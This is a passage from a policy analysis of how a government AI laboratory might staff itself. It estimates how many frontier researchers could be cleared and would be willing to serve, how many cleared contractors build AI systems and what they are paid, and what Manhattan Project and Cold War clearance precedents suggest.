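The estimate for allied nationals assumes that one in five non-citizens comes from a close ally and that these people would be cleared as often as naturalized citizens without close family in China. The evidence for the first assumption is thin. In the 2019 conference sample, Sheehan and Zhuang found that 11 percent of researchers at US institutions had first degrees from Europe, or about a sixth of those educated outside the United States. Canada, Japan, South Korea and other allies would add to that share. The share may have fallen since then. MacroPolo found that the proportion of top-tier researchers at US institutions who were educated in the United States or China rose from 58 to 75 percent between 2019 and 2022, leaving a smaller share from everywhere else.

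The estimate depends heavily on which countries count as allies. Extending eligibility only to British citizens would add less than three percentage points to the 55 percent, if Britain's share of non-citizens is the same as its share of the immigrants in CSET's study. India is not a treaty ally, but its share of the 2019 sample was as large as Europe's, so including Indian citizens would add about six points.

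Gladstone recommends "aggressively expanding" Limited Access Authorizations to bring in foreign talent. That alone would not produce the figures in the last row, because an authorization covers much less than a clearance. To reach them, the government would have to make allied nationals eligible for full clearances or keep the classification of the work low enough for an authorization to be useful.

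### Willingness to do classified work

Some people who could get a clearance may not want one. The most direct survey evidence is CSET's *Cool Projects or Expanding the Efficiency of the Murderous American War Machine*, which reports how AI professionals felt in 2020 about working on projects funded by the Defense Department. Thirty-eight percent were positive and 40 percent neutral. Respondents were more willing if the work had humanitarian applications or the money paid only for basic research. Around 40 percent said defensive applications, or stronger commitments to safety and privacy, would make them more willing.

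The survey had only 164 respondents, or 1.4 percent of those approached, so chance alone could move the 38 percent by about seven points in either direction. The low response rate is a bigger problem, because people with strong views may have been more likely to answer. A separate RAND survey of software engineers had 1,178 respondents but an even lower response rate of 1.1 percent. CSET compared the two surveys and found that in both, many technology workers were willing to work on Defense Department projects and comfortable with many military uses of AI.

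Counting only the positive respondents gives a willingness rate of about 40 percent. Adding half of the neutral ones gives about 60 percent, and adding all of them gives about 80 percent. Using these for the low, central and high cases produces the following usable shares:

| | Low | Central | High |
|---|---|---|---|
| Eligible share | 31% | 47% | 73% |
| Willing to apply and serve | 40% | 60% | 80% |
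| **Usable share** | **12%** | **28%** | **59%** |

Willingness affects the usable share more than any eligibility input does. In the central case, raising willingness from 40 to 80 percent raises the usable share from 19 to 37 percent, while varying the naturalization rate moves the share from 25 to 36 percent. At 70 percent willingness, the central result would be 33 percent.

The calculation also assumes that researchers in every group are equally willing to seek clearance, which may be wrong. A naturalized researcher with parents in Shanghai might not apply because the process could be long and humiliating and would probably end in a refusal. Such decisions would reduce the usable share very little, because few of these researchers would have been cleared. The share would fall more if many US-born researchers objected to military work on principle.

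Recent protests show that such objections exist but not how common they are. In a letter on April 27, 2026, more than 600 Google employees asked the company to reject a deal that would let the Pentagon use its AI in classified operations, according to AFP's *600 Google staff urge CEO to reject classified military AI contract* (2026). They included more than 20 directors and vice presidents. Organizers said hundreds of the signatories were AI researchers, according to Bloomberg's *Google Staff Urge Pichai to Refuse Classified Military AI Work* (2026). By early May the letter had around a thousand signatures, one Google DeepMind researcher told Fortune (2026).

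A thousand people is a small fraction of Google's workforce but could be a considerable fraction of its leading AI researchers, and the reports do not show how many were. The count could understate opposition. A person interviewed by Fortune said that organizing had become harder because Google shut down many internal mailing lists and its internal social network after staff protested against Project Maven, a Pentagon program for analyzing drone footage. The letter is also an imperfect measure of who would accept a clearance, because it concerned what the company should sell. Some signatories might accept a clearance to test a model for dangerous capabilities, and some people who did not sign might refuse to answer questions about their families.

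At least some lab employees, however, are willing to hold clearances. When OpenAI defended its agreement with the Pentagon, it said that staff with US security clearances would work with government personnel (Bloomberg's *OpenAI Defends Pentagon Deal, Claims Safety Exceeds Anthropic's*). It also has a team that handles employees' clearances and access to classified programs, and its job advertisement, *Personnel Security Specialist*, describes a "high-volume operational queue". But OpenAI has not said how many employees hold clearances, and those who do may mostly be engineers who install models for government customers or people who already had clearances when they were hired.

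None of this evidence shows whether staff would accept the conditions a government AI laboratory might impose. Gladstone thinks security for such a project should include continuous monitoring of staff, detailed questions about relatives and travel, and inspection of personal phones and laptops. It also favors building new facilities far from cities. It suspects that many of the best researchers would accept all this because they see their work as a calling and would not want to be left behind. Dean Ball, then a research fellow at the Mercatus Center, disagreed, telling AI Frontiers that top engineers ordered to live in rural North Dakota would join a startup instead.

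Both views are guesses, but Ball's is more plausible because researchers can easily leave. California does not enforce non-compete agreements, and jhallard writes that a surprising fraction of core researchers are already worth tens or hundreds of millions of dollars. A pay rise may not make up for their losing control over where they live and what they can publish. Gladstone's view would be more plausible if the government stopped private labs from doing the same work, since researchers could then do it nowhere else in the country.

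A better survey would describe a specific job, including its location, monitoring, and limits on travel and publication, and ask researchers whether they would apply. It would also need to record citizenship, because the willingness of people who cannot get a clearance does not affect the result. Researchers' answers might still change in a crisis or once their closest colleagues had decided.

### Why the headcount can mislead

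A lab-wide average doesn't show how the losses are distributed across teams. Gladstone notes that lab researchers recommend and hire people through their social networks, which could lead to teams whose members share a university or a country of origin. Suppose a lab has two teams of 50, and 45 people on the first could get a clearance but only two on the second. The eligible share would be 47 percent, the same as in the central case, but the second team would effectively close while the first could carry on almost as before.

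Small teams could lose all their members even without such clustering. Suppose a laboratory has ten four-person specialist groups, each responsible for something like the numerical stability of training runs. If each person independently has a 28 percent chance of being both cleared and willing, any one group has a 27 percent chance of losing everyone, and there is about a 96 percent chance that at least one group will. The laboratory would need to know which groups would lose everyone before it moved the work, and could start by training substitutes for their members.

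A count of departures would also give every researcher equal weight, though some matter far more than others. jhallard argues that a handful of researchers can make the difference between a leading lab and an average one, and that a researcher at the 99th percentile may earn 50 times as much as one at the 75th. This is an insider's judgment, but Yang Zhilin's career illustrates the point. He was one of the few Chinese researchers traced by Sheehan and Zhuang who returned to China, and he founded Moonshot AI, which has raised more than a billion dollars and produces the Kimi models.

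The most important people could be easier or harder to clear than the average. Senior researchers who came to the United States 20 years ago have had time to naturalize, which would raise the eligible share among them. But in a group like the 11 immigrants whom Meta recruited for its Superintelligence Lab, the share could be much lower than the central estimate. Chance also matters more in small groups. If a project depended on 50 people drawn at random from the lab, the central estimate implies that 14 of them could be cleared on average, but the number could easily be eight or 20.

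Keeping the top researchers may not be enough either. jhallard points out that Meta hired top researchers from OpenAI and DeepMind with pay packages worth tens of millions of dollars and still had not caught up with the leading US labs by early 2026. If much of a lab's ability depends on particular people working together, a government AI laboratory that cleared only half of every team could lose more than half of those teams' ability.

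The labs are trying to automate much of their own research and engineering, and a laboratory that succeeded would need fewer cleared people. jhallard imagines that a lab might eventually depend on as few as 50 people whose judgment AI could not replace, and considers it an open question whether even they would remain necessary. As long as people are needed, each refusal would be more disruptive to a smaller staff, because fewer colleagues could take over the work.

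## What the existing cleared technical workforce could supply, and at what pay

A government AI laboratory could try to replace the researchers it lost with engineers who already hold clearances. Millions of people are eligible for classified work, but a rough estimate is that only 1,200 to 4,200 contractor employees both build AI systems and hold the highest clearances. They would cost far less than frontier lab staff and could probably do much of the testing, security and operations work. But there is little evidence that they could train a frontier model without help.

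### How many cleared people build AI systems

About 5.5 million people in the Defense Department's records were eligible for access to classified information in early fiscal 2026, up from 4.6 million in 2021, according to ClearanceJobs. Only 2.2 to 2.4 million of them held jobs that used that eligibility. The Performance Accountability Council publishes the data. It counts people who have left their posts but remain eligible, and it omits four intelligence agencies, including the National Security Agency, so the 5.5 million figure is not comparable with the government-wide figure of 4.2 million for October 2019.

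The Top Secret population is much smaller. It was 1.36 million in late 2015, according to the Federation of American Scientists' *Security-Cleared Population Continues to Shrink*, and about the same in 2019. There appears to be no newer government-wide count, and none that divides clearance holders by occupation.

*The 2026 Security Clearance Compensation Report* (ClearanceJobs, 2026), a survey of 11,533 clearance holders, is the best substitute. Seven percent of respondents worked in software and 2 percent in data science. About 41 percent held either a Top Secret clearance with SCI access or a clearance from an intelligence agency. The table applies these proportions to the roughly 984,000 contractor employees in continuous vetting.

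| Group | Number | Basis |
|---|---|---|
| Contractor employees in continuous vetting | 984,000 | Official count |
| Software and data science staff | about 89,000 | Survey proportions |
| Those with SCI or intelligence-agency clearances | about 36,000 | Survey proportions |
| Staff who build AI systems, at any clearance level | 3,000–10,000 | Rough estimate |
| Those with SCI or intelligence-agency clearances | 1,200–4,200 | Rough estimate |
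| Those who have trained a frontier model | Unknown | No data |

*Identifying the AI Development Workforce* (Rathinam and Kinoshita, 2026), a CSET study that used job advertisements and online profiles, estimated that 519,000 people, or 0.3 percent of US workers, develop AI systems. Applying that percentage to cleared contractors gives about 3,000 people who build AI systems. The study also found that 52 percent of data scientist advertisements were for AI development, and applying that percentage to the contractors' data scientists gives about 10,000. The true number could be higher, because some software engineers also build AI systems.

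Neither method is precise. The survey covers federal employees as well as contractors, and its respondents chose to take part. The calculation also assumes that AI developers hold high-level clearances as often as everyone else in the survey. Rathinam and Kinoshita acknowledge that their data miss people with no online presence, but consider this a small problem in such a technical field. It could matter more for people who are not free to describe their work.

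Even so, a laboratory that needed 500 AI developers with SCI access would have to hire between an eighth and two-fifths of all such developers working for contractors. Their current employers, many of which work on other national security projects, would have to replace them. AI and machine-learning engineers already rank second in ClearanceJobs' *Top 5 Most In-Demand Cleared Jobs in 2026 and How to Recruit* (2026).

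Few cleared technical workers are likely to have worked on a frontier model. In testimony to Congress, Fist (2025), of the Institute for Progress, said that the people building the most capable models were often in their twenties and almost entirely outside government. Only 7 percent of respondents to the ClearanceJobs survey belonged to Generation Z, and half were non-managers with at least ten years' experience. Cleared workers may know a lot about secure systems but have had no chance to work on a training run that uses tens of thousands of chips.

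### What a clearance adds to pay

Average pay rises steeply with the level of clearance:

| Clearance | Average total pay, 2025 |
|---|---|
| Secret (Defense Department) | $107,439 |
| Top Secret (Defense Department) | $126,839 |
| Top Secret with SCI (Defense Department) | $139,261 |
| Q or L (Energy Department) | $127,155 |
| Intelligence agency | $165,063 |

The pay differences between clearance levels overstate the value of the clearance itself. Respondents in Washington, Maryland and Virginia, where much intelligence work is done, earned about $20,000 more than those elsewhere. If every SCI holder worked in that region and every Secret holder worked elsewhere, location could explain up to $20,000 of the $31,800 pay gap. Occupation and experience would account for some of the rest. The survey does not compare people at different clearance levels who do the same job in the same place.

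The survey also has no uncleared workers for comparison. The nearest group is the 8 percent of respondents who have a clearance but work in a job that does not need one. They averaged $98,054, while contractors averaged $129,264, or 32 percent more. Differences in occupation and career stage probably explain some of that gap.

ClearanceJobs is a recruitment company, so it benefits when employers believe that cleared workers are scarce and valuable. It invited people to take its survey through its own site and messages, which probably reached many who were looking for work. The survey also excluded anyone earning more than $400,000, so it would have left out the best-paid cleared engineers at a frontier lab.

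There appears to be no independent study that controls for occupation and location. *What a Security Clearance Is Actually Worth*, a post from a rival recruiter, uses the same survey figures. ClearanceJobs conceded in *The Elusive but Definite Monetary Value of a Security Clearance* (2018) that putting an exact price on a clearance is "virtually impossible". A pay premium very likely exists, but a laboratory should not assume it is 32 percent when budgeting.

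### Why employers pay more

Employers pay a premium mainly to avoid the wait. Boeing's *Jobs for professionals with security clearance* tells applicants that employers look for active clearances because they reduce time and cost. If a contractor hired an uncleared software engineer at the survey average of $155,223 and had no unclassified work to offer, it would spend about $103,000 on salary during the average 243-day wait for a Top Secret clearance. Paying a cleared engineer $25,000 a year more would cost less than that unless the engineer stayed more than about four years. Nearly half of the survey's respondents had been with their employer for two years or less.

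The supply of cleared workers responds slowly to higher pay because a person needs a sponsor to apply for a clearance. An engineer attracted by the pay can't simply take a course, as they could for a machine-learning job, and has to find an employer willing to wait for the clearance.

More than 3 million people have unused eligibility, which seems to contradict this account. ClearanceJobs argues that the shortage is often a failure to match cleared people with cleared jobs. That may be true of common occupations, but the recent growth in the cleared population is unlikely to have produced many machine-learning engineers, because the Performance Accountability Council attributes it to military and federal law enforcement hiring.

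### Three salaries and the cost of 500 researchers

Federal pay rules would let a government AI laboratory match what cleared engineers earn now, but not what frontier labs pay. The General Schedule, which covers most federal professionals, has a 2025 salary limit of $195,200, according to the America First Policy Institute. Awards and bonuses can raise total pay to $250,600.

| Pay level | One person per year | 500 people per year |
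|---|---|---|
| Cleared software engineer, survey average | $155,223 | $78 million |
| Federal ceiling, including bonuses | $250,600 | $125 million |
| Median software engineer at an AI company | over $500,000 | over $250 million |
| Average employee at Anthropic | over $1.2 million | over $600 million |

The last row comes from a TechRadar article, *Anthropic employee wages are now costing the AI giant over $100,000* (Hale, 2026), which gives the monthly cost per employee. This company-wide average is only a rough guide to researchers' pay, and it probably includes shares, which could lose value. The institute's figure of over $500,000 is more conservative, but it covers software engineers, and leading researchers can earn many times as much.

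Hiring 500 people at Anthropic's average cost per employee would cost about $475 million a year more than hiring them at the federal pay ceiling. Congress could afford that for a project it considered vital, but an agency could not decide to pay it on its own. The government's personnel office can approve "critical position pay" above the ceiling for particular jobs. The institute also wants Congress to let each agency hire up to 20 AI experts on special terms, but 25 agencies would have to use their full allowance to reach 500.

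These ceilings would not apply to a contractor-operated laboratory, but it would still need a contract under which the government agreed to cover such salaries. The Energy Department clearance holders in the survey averaged about $127,000, so paying frontier rates would depart sharply from present practice. Cleared engineers could also resent working beside researchers from frontier labs who earned eight times as much.

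Matching a private lab's pay might not be enough to recruit researchers who own shares in one. The institute notes that joining the government can mean selling most of one's holdings in private technology companies. Someone who expected those shares to double would count the lost gain as part of the cost of moving.

### Clearing researchers or retraining cleared engineers

The case for retraining is strongest for jobs close to ordinary software engineering. CSET's *AI hiring is hard but that doesn't mean there's a skills gap* argues that any shortage is probably confined to highly specialized roles such as research scientists. It quotes the MIT economist David Autor, who said that most AI tools do not take years to learn, unlike surgery or nuclear engineering. An engineer who keeps a supercomputer running for weapons simulations already has some of the skills needed to run an AI training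 cluster. The case is weakest for the people who design frontier training runs and fix them when they fail, because that is specialized research work, and these are the people a government AI laboratory would find hardest to replace.

Cleared staff at Los Alamos use frontier models, but OpenAI trained those models. The Institute for Law & AI lists federally funded research centers, which include the weapons laboratories, among the places with AI security expertise. But it also writes that frontier companies employ hundreds of researchers on safety and security alone. There appears to be no public example of a national laboratory or the NSA retraining its staff to build a model that matched the best commercial ones.

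OpenAI advertised for an *Applied AI Engineer, Cyber, Government* who has an active Top Secret clearance with SCI access, a full-scope polygraph and at least seven years of technical security experience, preferably supporting the NSA or similar missions. The engineer would build and test security tools that use OpenAI's models at a customer's site in Maryland. OpenAI seems to expect cleared security specialists to learn to apply its models, but the advertisement does not mention training.

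A government AI laboratory would have to compete with private employers for cleared engineers. One OpenAI job for cleared engineers pays $211,000 to $302,000 plus equity, while NSA employees in the ClearanceJobs survey averaged $152,554. Even the bottom of OpenAI's range is above the General Schedule pay limit.

OpenAI also has researchers with clearances. OpenAI's *Our agreement with the Department of War* (2026) says its agreement with the Pentagon promised "cleared safety and alignment researchers in the loop". A job-board copy of OpenAI's *Security Researcher, Trusted Computing and Cryptography* says applicants do not need a clearance but must be eligible for sponsorship. That job pays $324,000 to $490,000, more than the one that requires an active clearance. The two jobs differ in other ways, but the comparison suggests that the company would rather find the right expert for a research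 position and wait for the clearance.

Some cleared staff may mainly connect the government with technical teams. OpenAI's *National Security Cyber Evaluation Lead* calls for a Top Secret clearance with SCI access, but says technical leads elsewhere in the company will often design, run and interpret the evaluations. It does not say whether those leads are cleared. Anthropic relied on other companies for part of its classified work. Fortune (2026) reports that, under a 2024 deal, Palantir and Amazon Web Services provided the secure infrastructure that let the Defense Department use Claude on classified networks. Both arrangements let a small number of cleared people accomplish more, but they work because most of the model's development happens outside the classified project.

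If a cleared engineer needed a year at a frontier lab to learn its methods, retraining could take longer than clearing an American researcher with a simple background. But retraining could replace people who cannot get a clearance at all. Under the central estimate in the previous section, a frontier lab with 1,000 technical staff would supply about 280 people who were both clearable and willing. A government laboratory that needed 500 would have to find the other 220 elsewhere.

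It would make sense to get clearances for the researchers who design and direct training runs, and to retrain already cleared engineers for testing, security and cluster operations. The retraining should begin before officials classify the work, while a Chinese or Canadian researcher can still sit beside a cleared engineer and explain why a run failed. Once the work is classified, the researcher could still teach general methods but could not look at the problem the engineer was trying to solve.

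### How to tell whether retraining is failing

After a year of retraining, a laboratory could test its engineers by having them reproduce an older, unclassified model as a team, without help. A frontier lab would already know the model's performance and how much computing power its training took. If the engineers needed twice as much computing power to reach the same performance, or could not finish the training run, they would not be ready to train a larger model. The laboratory should set the passing standard in advance, because managers who had spent a year on the program would be tempted to excuse a poor result.

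During real projects, the best warning sign would be how often the engineers called in researchers from a frontier lab. Frequent calls would be normal in the first few months. If the engineers still could not diagnose most failed runs on their own after 18 months, the laboratory would still depend on the researchers they were supposed to replace. A widening gap between the laboratory's models and commercial ones trained with similar computing power would point to the same problem, though poor data or outdated chips could also widen the gap.

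Retraining could also succeed technically and still fail to staff the laboratory, because an engineer with both a clearance and frontier experience would be more valuable to OpenAI than one with only a clearance. In the ClearanceJobs survey, 78 percent of respondents said they were at least somewhat likely to change jobs within a year, though far fewer may do so. If a quarter of 500 retrained engineers left each year, only about 210 would remain after three years. The laboratory would then have to raise pay or keep training replacements, and the government would have paid to train many of the private labs' cleared staff.

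## How the Manhattan Project and early Cold War programs employed émigré scientists

The Manhattan Project, the secret program that built the first atomic bombs, employed several leading scientists who were not US citizens. General Leslie Groves, the Army engineer who ran it from September 1942, could clear people over security objections, and sometimes did so within weeks. Soviet intelligence had at least four sources at Los Alamos, the project's weapons laboratory. Three were born in the United States, and one was a German-born British citizen whom American officials admitted on British assurances.

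### Which émigrés were citizens

Some of the project's best-known émigrés had naturalized before it began, so a citizens-only rule would not have barred them.

| Scientist | Born in | Citizenship during the project | Position under present rules |
|---|---|---|---|
| John von Neumann | Hungary | US since 1937 | Eligible to apply |
| Hans Bethe | Germany | US since 1941 | Eligible to apply |
| Edward Teller | Hungary | US since 1941 | Eligible to apply, but with parents in an enemy country |
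| Leo Szilard | Hungary | US from March 1943 | Barred until 1943 |
| Enrico Fermi | Italy | US from July 1944 | Barred until 1944 |
| Joseph Rotblat | Poland | Polish | Probably barred throughout |

Teller might still have been denied a clearance, because his parents and sister lived in Budapest throughout the war and Hungary was fighting on Germany's side. An applicant in that position today would face the "very heavy burden" that the engineer with parents in China did not meet.

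The government was slow to clear Fermi, even though he was a Nobel laureate who had fled Mussolini. *Bringing Fermi in on the Bomb (1943)* (Wellerstein, 2012) reports that in September 1940 Vannevar Bush, who directed the government's wartime research, was withholding information from him until the Army gave its view. By the following summer, after "a good deal of protest", the Army had cleared him for a small part of the work at Columbia University, and only in a subordinate role. To travel, he needed a 90-day permit that listed the five places he could visit. He got full clearance in late 1942, at about the time he finished the first nuclear reactor. It may have helped that the attorney general had stopped treating Italians as enemy aliens that October.

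Fermi became a US citizen 19 months after his reactor first ran and a year before the first bomb test. Current rules allow no exception that would give a non-citizen access to Restricted Data, so under them he could not have joined the weapons work until he became a citizen.

Wellerstein doubts that the project would have succeeded without its German, Hungarian and Italian scientists, and names seven whose absence would have "gutted" Los Alamos. But three of the seven (Bethe, Teller and Eugene Wigner) were already citizens by 1941. His argument is therefore a stronger case against excluding people by birthplace than against excluding non-citizens, though losing Fermi alone would have been serious.

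### Who could waive an objection, and how fast

Wartime contractors could employ non-citizens on classified work if the government department concerned consented. The War, Navy and Justice Departments and the Maritime Commission cut the wait for consent to two weeks or less, according to the Jewish Telegraphic Agency's *Government Contractors Asked to Utilize Supply of Alien Manpower*. If a contractor needed a qualified non-citizen and had no reason to doubt the person's loyalty, it had to help with the application. Failing to employ such a person breached the contract's anti-discrimination clause. Today's industrial security rule instead requires contractors to make every effort to keep non-citizens out of classified work.

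The bomb project had its own security organization, which Bush argued it needed partly because the Army and Navy balked at clearing people like Fermi. He expected similar trouble clearing two Americans, J. Robert Oppenheimer and Arthur Compton, because of political causes they had supported.

Groves weighed the risk a person posed against what that person could contribute. Security staff made extra checks on scientists who had recently arrived from abroad, especially from areas under Axis control, but finishing the bomb came first. "Speed of accomplishment was paramount," he recalled in a passage quoted in the National Counterintelligence Center's *Security and the Manhattan Project*.

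The clearest example is Oppenheimer, who was born in New York but whose brother, wife and friends had Communist pasts. Groves chose him to direct Los Alamos in February 1943, when he had only an interim clearance. On June 29 an Army counterintelligence officer, Boris Pash, reported that Oppenheimer might still be connected with the Communist Party. Pash recommended warning him and assigning him bodyguards who would also watch him. Groves visited Los Alamos and directed on July 15 that Oppenheimer be cleared. A few days later he put the order in writing, requiring clearance "irrespective of the information which you have concerning Mr. Oppenheimer".

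Members of the British team going to America had to be British citizens, but Joseph Rotblat, a Polish physicist working in Liverpool, received an exception in about two weeks. He refused to give up his nationality because he planned to return to Poland after the war and rebuild science teaching there. His team left without him in 1943, but Groves soon agreed to admit him, and he set out for Los Alamos in January 1944, according to the National Museum of Nuclear Science & History's *Manhattan Project Spotlight*. Groves admitted him even though his wife had been in German-occupied Warsaw when he lost touch with her. Adjudicators today would treat a wife under an enemy's control as a severe problem.

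Bush also saw a security reason to employ scientists whose reliability was in doubt. He wrote in February 1942 that it was often better to "take a man in case of doubt" than to leave him without any control. A physicist who already understood fission could be more dangerous outside the project, where nobody had sworn him to secrecy. In some cases Bush would hire such a man and give him no new information.

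Szilard was treated more harshly under this policy. He had conceived of the nuclear chain reaction, but he quarreled constantly with the project's managers. When Compton tried to move him out of the Chicago laboratory in October 1942, Groves drafted a letter for the secretary of war asking the attorney general to intern Szilard as an enemy alien for the rest of the war. Groves never sent the letter, and *Leo Szilard*, a historical page from the Energy Department's OSTI, credits a hasty telegram from Compton for that.

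Groves had agents follow Szilard. In June 1943 he ordered them to continue "despite the barrenness of the results", according to Wellerstein's *The plot against Leo Szilard* (2015). Szilard had become a citizen three months earlier, but naturalization did not end the suspicion. Fermi, whom Groves trusted far more, had a bodyguard who went everywhere with him. In a comment on Wellerstein's article about Fermi, the historian Stan Norris adds that Groves told the guard to listen to Fermi's conversations and hide that he understood Italian.

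### What compartments kept from people

Compartmentalization was the main protection against a mistaken waiver. Under project rules, employees received only the information they needed for their jobs and, where possible, worked in small teams that could not inspect or discuss one another's work. Managers also split equipment orders so that no supplier would make and assemble an item in the same place.

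Exchanges between laboratories needed written agreements. In June 1943 Groves, Compton and Oppenheimer specified what information the Chicago laboratory and Los Alamos could share and named the people who could share it. The agreement ruled out exchanges about production reactors, military weapons and the timing of various developments.

Inside Los Alamos the policy was much looser. Oppenheimer and others had insisted that its scientists be able to discuss problems with colleagues working on different ones. Groves accepted this but isolated the laboratory, so that information could come in but generally not go out. Rotblat could therefore attend weekly meetings about the whole laboratory's work. In Britain, officials had hidden from him the existence of the committee his research served, because he was not a British citizen.

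About 200,000 people worked on the American, British and Canadian projects, but only a few hundred knew enough to give the Soviet Union sweeping and vital information, according to *Soviet Atomic Espionage* (1951), a congressional staff study for the Joint Committee on Atomic Energy. Many of the others did not know they were working on a bomb. Restricting what workers knew was effective against leaks by a machine operator at a uranium plant, but it offered much less protection against a physicist at Los Alamos, where most of the important foreign scientists worked.

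Scientists complained that compartmentalization hindered their work. Szilard told Congress that the United States could have had uranium bombs 18 months earlier if people had been able to put their results together, though this was one critic's guess and cannot be tested. The physicist Edward Condon left Los Alamos after a month, comparing the policy to working with "three hands tied behind your back". James Franck, a German-born physicist, conceded after the war that secrecy had been necessary but thought it had wasted talent and time. Groves believed that compartmentalization had made the project more efficient by keeping scientists from satisfying their curiosity about other people's work.

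### The spies at Los Alamos

Groves's security staff caught none of the four known Soviet sources at Los Alamos while they worked there. The project's internal history concluded that prompt action had prevented any substantial leak of information, according to the Federation of American Scientists' *“Ingenuity” Could Not Prevent Atom Bomb Espionage*.

| Spy | Born in | Position at Los Alamos | Publicly identified |
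|---|---|---|---|
| Klaus Fuchs | Germany | Physicist in the British team | 1950 |
| David Greenglass | United States | Army machinist | 1950 |
| Theodore Hall | United States | Junior physicist | 1995 |
| Oscar Seborer | United States | Army technician | 2019 |

Fuchs had been a Communist in Germany before he fled the Nazis in 1933. Britain interned him early in the war, then cleared him for its own bomb project in 1941, a year before he became a British citizen. He had volunteered to work for Soviet intelligence by 1942, according to The National Archives' *Klaus Fuchs, atom spy*. He reached the United States in late 1943 and moved to Los Alamos in August 1944.

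British officials knew in 1941 that Gestapo reports named Fuchs as a Communist, but they could not check this and had little reason to trust the Gestapo. The Americans knew less, and because Britain was a sovereign ally, they accepted its written assurance that Fuchs was trustworthy without asking what evidence supported it.

A modern investigation might not have stopped Fuchs either. For a Limited Access Authorization, investigators must be able to examine a ten-year period, which in his case would have begun in late 1933, after he left Germany. A careful inquiry in Britain could still have found grounds for concern, since Fuchs later confessed that he had associated mainly with Marxists there for six years before the war. The larger weakness was relying on another government's vetting, and the Energy Department still allows access on the basis of a foreign government's security assurance.

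Hall and Greenglass would have met any citizenship requirement. Hall, born in New York City, arrived in 1944, the year he graduated from Harvard, and gave the Soviets information about the plutonium bomb. He said decades later that he had feared an American nuclear monopoly. The FBI questioned him in 1951, but prosecutors never charged him. Greenglass had joined the Young Communist League as a teenager. He made molds for the bomb's explosive lenses without knowing what they were for until his wife, whom Soviet agents had briefed, told him. Even though he was only a machinist, compartmentalization did not stop him from then collecting information well beyond his assigned duties.

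The fourth spy, Seborer, had studied electrical engineering before he joined the Army and came from a family with many Communist connections. *Project SOLO and the Seborers* (Klehr and Haynes, 2019) identified him from FBI files that had been public since 2011. He was exposed 24 years after Hall, which suggests that the list of spies may still be incomplete.

A citizens-only rule would have kept out one of the four spies, Fuchs, who was possibly the most damaging. In 1951 the Joint Committee ranked him far above the other spies it knew of, but it had not yet heard of Hall. Historians now regard either Fuchs or Hall as the most important, according to The MIT Press Reader's *The Untold Story of the First U.S.-Based Nuclear Spy*.

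The committee estimated that Fuchs, Greenglass and two scientists from the Anglo-Canadian project, Allan Nunn May and Bruno Pontecorvo, had together advanced the Soviet program by at least 18 months. It counted Pontecorvo because he had fled to the Soviet Union in 1950, though it could not show that he had spied before then. Groves and Oppenheimer each thought that Fuchs alone might have saved the Soviets a year.

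Excluding Fuchs would also have deprived the project of a physicist whom Bethe, his supervisor, called one of the most valuable men in his division. If the Americans had refused the whole British team to avoid the risk, they would have lost far more. The committee found that American scientists agreed almost unanimously that British and Canadian colleagues had made it possible to finish the bomb in time.

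### Formal clearances after 1946

Congress replaced Groves's discretion with a legal procedure in the Atomic Energy Act of 1946. During the war, local security officers had cleared routine cases and referred doubts about loyalty to headquarters, which approved many people as calculated risks and kept some under surveillance. Anyone the Army refused lost the job or moved to less sensitive work, without a hearing. Under the new law, contractors could not let anyone see Restricted Data until the FBI had investigated the person's character, associations and loyalty, and the civilian Atomic Energy Commission had found that access would not endanger the country's security.

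The wartime project hired tens of thousands of people before anyone could investigate them thoroughly. The FBI had no responsibility for vetting project staff before 1947, so AI Frontiers is wrong that the bureau rigorously checked each of the nearly 129,000 people employed at the project's peak. A planner who relied on that account would wrongly conclude that the project had combined great speed with full investigations.

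The new system did not immediately end reliance on allies. When Britain asked the commission to clear Fuchs for a November 1947 conference in Washington on declassification, the commission approved the request in 16 days.

The Atomic Energy Act of 1946 left officials less room for judgments like Groves's wartime decision to clear Oppenheimer. At the 1954 hearing that cost Oppenheimer his clearance, Groves defended that decision but testified that he would not clear Oppenheimer under the act as he interpreted it. The facts about Oppenheimer's past had changed little, but the government no longer had to finish a bomb before the war ended, and the legal test gave less weight to how badly it needed him.

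### Operation Paperclip and Qian Xuesen

The armed forces continued to recruit foreigners whose skills they badly wanted. Operation Paperclip brought roughly 1,600 German and Austrian specialists to the United States after the war, including Wernher von Braun and much of his rocket team. President Truman's policy excluded anyone who had been more than a nominal Nazi. Von Braun had been an SS officer, and concentration camp prisoners had built his V-2 missiles under conditions that killed thousands. Officials evaded the policy by having damaging security reports on some recruits rewritten.

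Wernher von Braun arrived in 1945, developed missiles for the Army and became a US citizen in 1955. His colleague Arthur Rudolph, who had managed V-2 production at a factory that used prisoner labor, also became a citizen, but he gave up his citizenship and left the country in 1984 after the Justice Department investigated his past.

Paperclip is good evidence that the government can put recent enemies to work on weapons within months, but a poor model for a waiver. Groves acknowledged the information against Oppenheimer and took responsibility for overriding it, whereas Paperclip officials changed the information about their recruits, which made it harder to hold anyone responsible for the decision. Paperclip's security problem was also unusual because Nazi Germany no longer existed to demand secrets from its former engineers.

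Qian Xuesen came to the United States from China to study in 1935, helped found the Jet Propulsion Laboratory in California, and did classified rocket research for the US military during World War II while still a Chinese citizen. In 1945 the Army sent him to Germany, where he questioned Wernher von Braun. He applied for US citizenship in 1949. In June 1950 the Army revoked his clearance over allegations that he had belonged to the Communist Party in the 1930s, which he denied.

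Qian then decided to return to China. US officials seized his papers, detained him for about two weeks and opened deportation proceedings, but kept him from leaving for five years in case his knowledge was still useful to Beijing. They let him go in 1955 during negotiations over Americans held in China. He led the Chinese missile program from its early years, and in 1966 China tested a missile carrying a live nuclear warhead. Dan Kimball, who had been the Navy's undersecretary in 1950, later called the treatment of Qian the stupidest thing the country had ever done.

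Kimball's judgment assumes that Qian would have stayed if he had kept his clearance. That is likely, because he had applied for citizenship, but he had aging family in China and might have gone back eventually. China also had Soviet help with missiles in the late 1950s and would have built them without him, probably later. The case is still the best historical warning that excluding a researcher can transfer skills to a rival. Detaining him for five years made matters worse, since it gave him time to grow bitter and did not stop him from leaving.

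### How far the comparison holds for AI

The most useful feature of the wartime system was that one official, Groves, was responsible for both secrecy and results. He wrote in 1947 that Oppenheimer would not have been cleared by "any agency whose sole responsibility was military security". An adjudicator today may be blamed for clearing a spy but is unlikely to be blamed for a delayed project. A government AI laboratory could give its director similar authority over clearances for naturalized citizens, using the waivers that SEAD 4 already allows. The agency head's power to make exceptions would partly serve the same purpose for non-citizens, but it would not give them access to Restricted Data.

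Groves made these decisions personally for a small number of people. In the earlier example of a lab with 450 non-citizens among 1,000 technical staff, an official who decided one case each working day would need almost two years. The official would have to delegate most of the decisions, which would make it less clear who was accountable for them.

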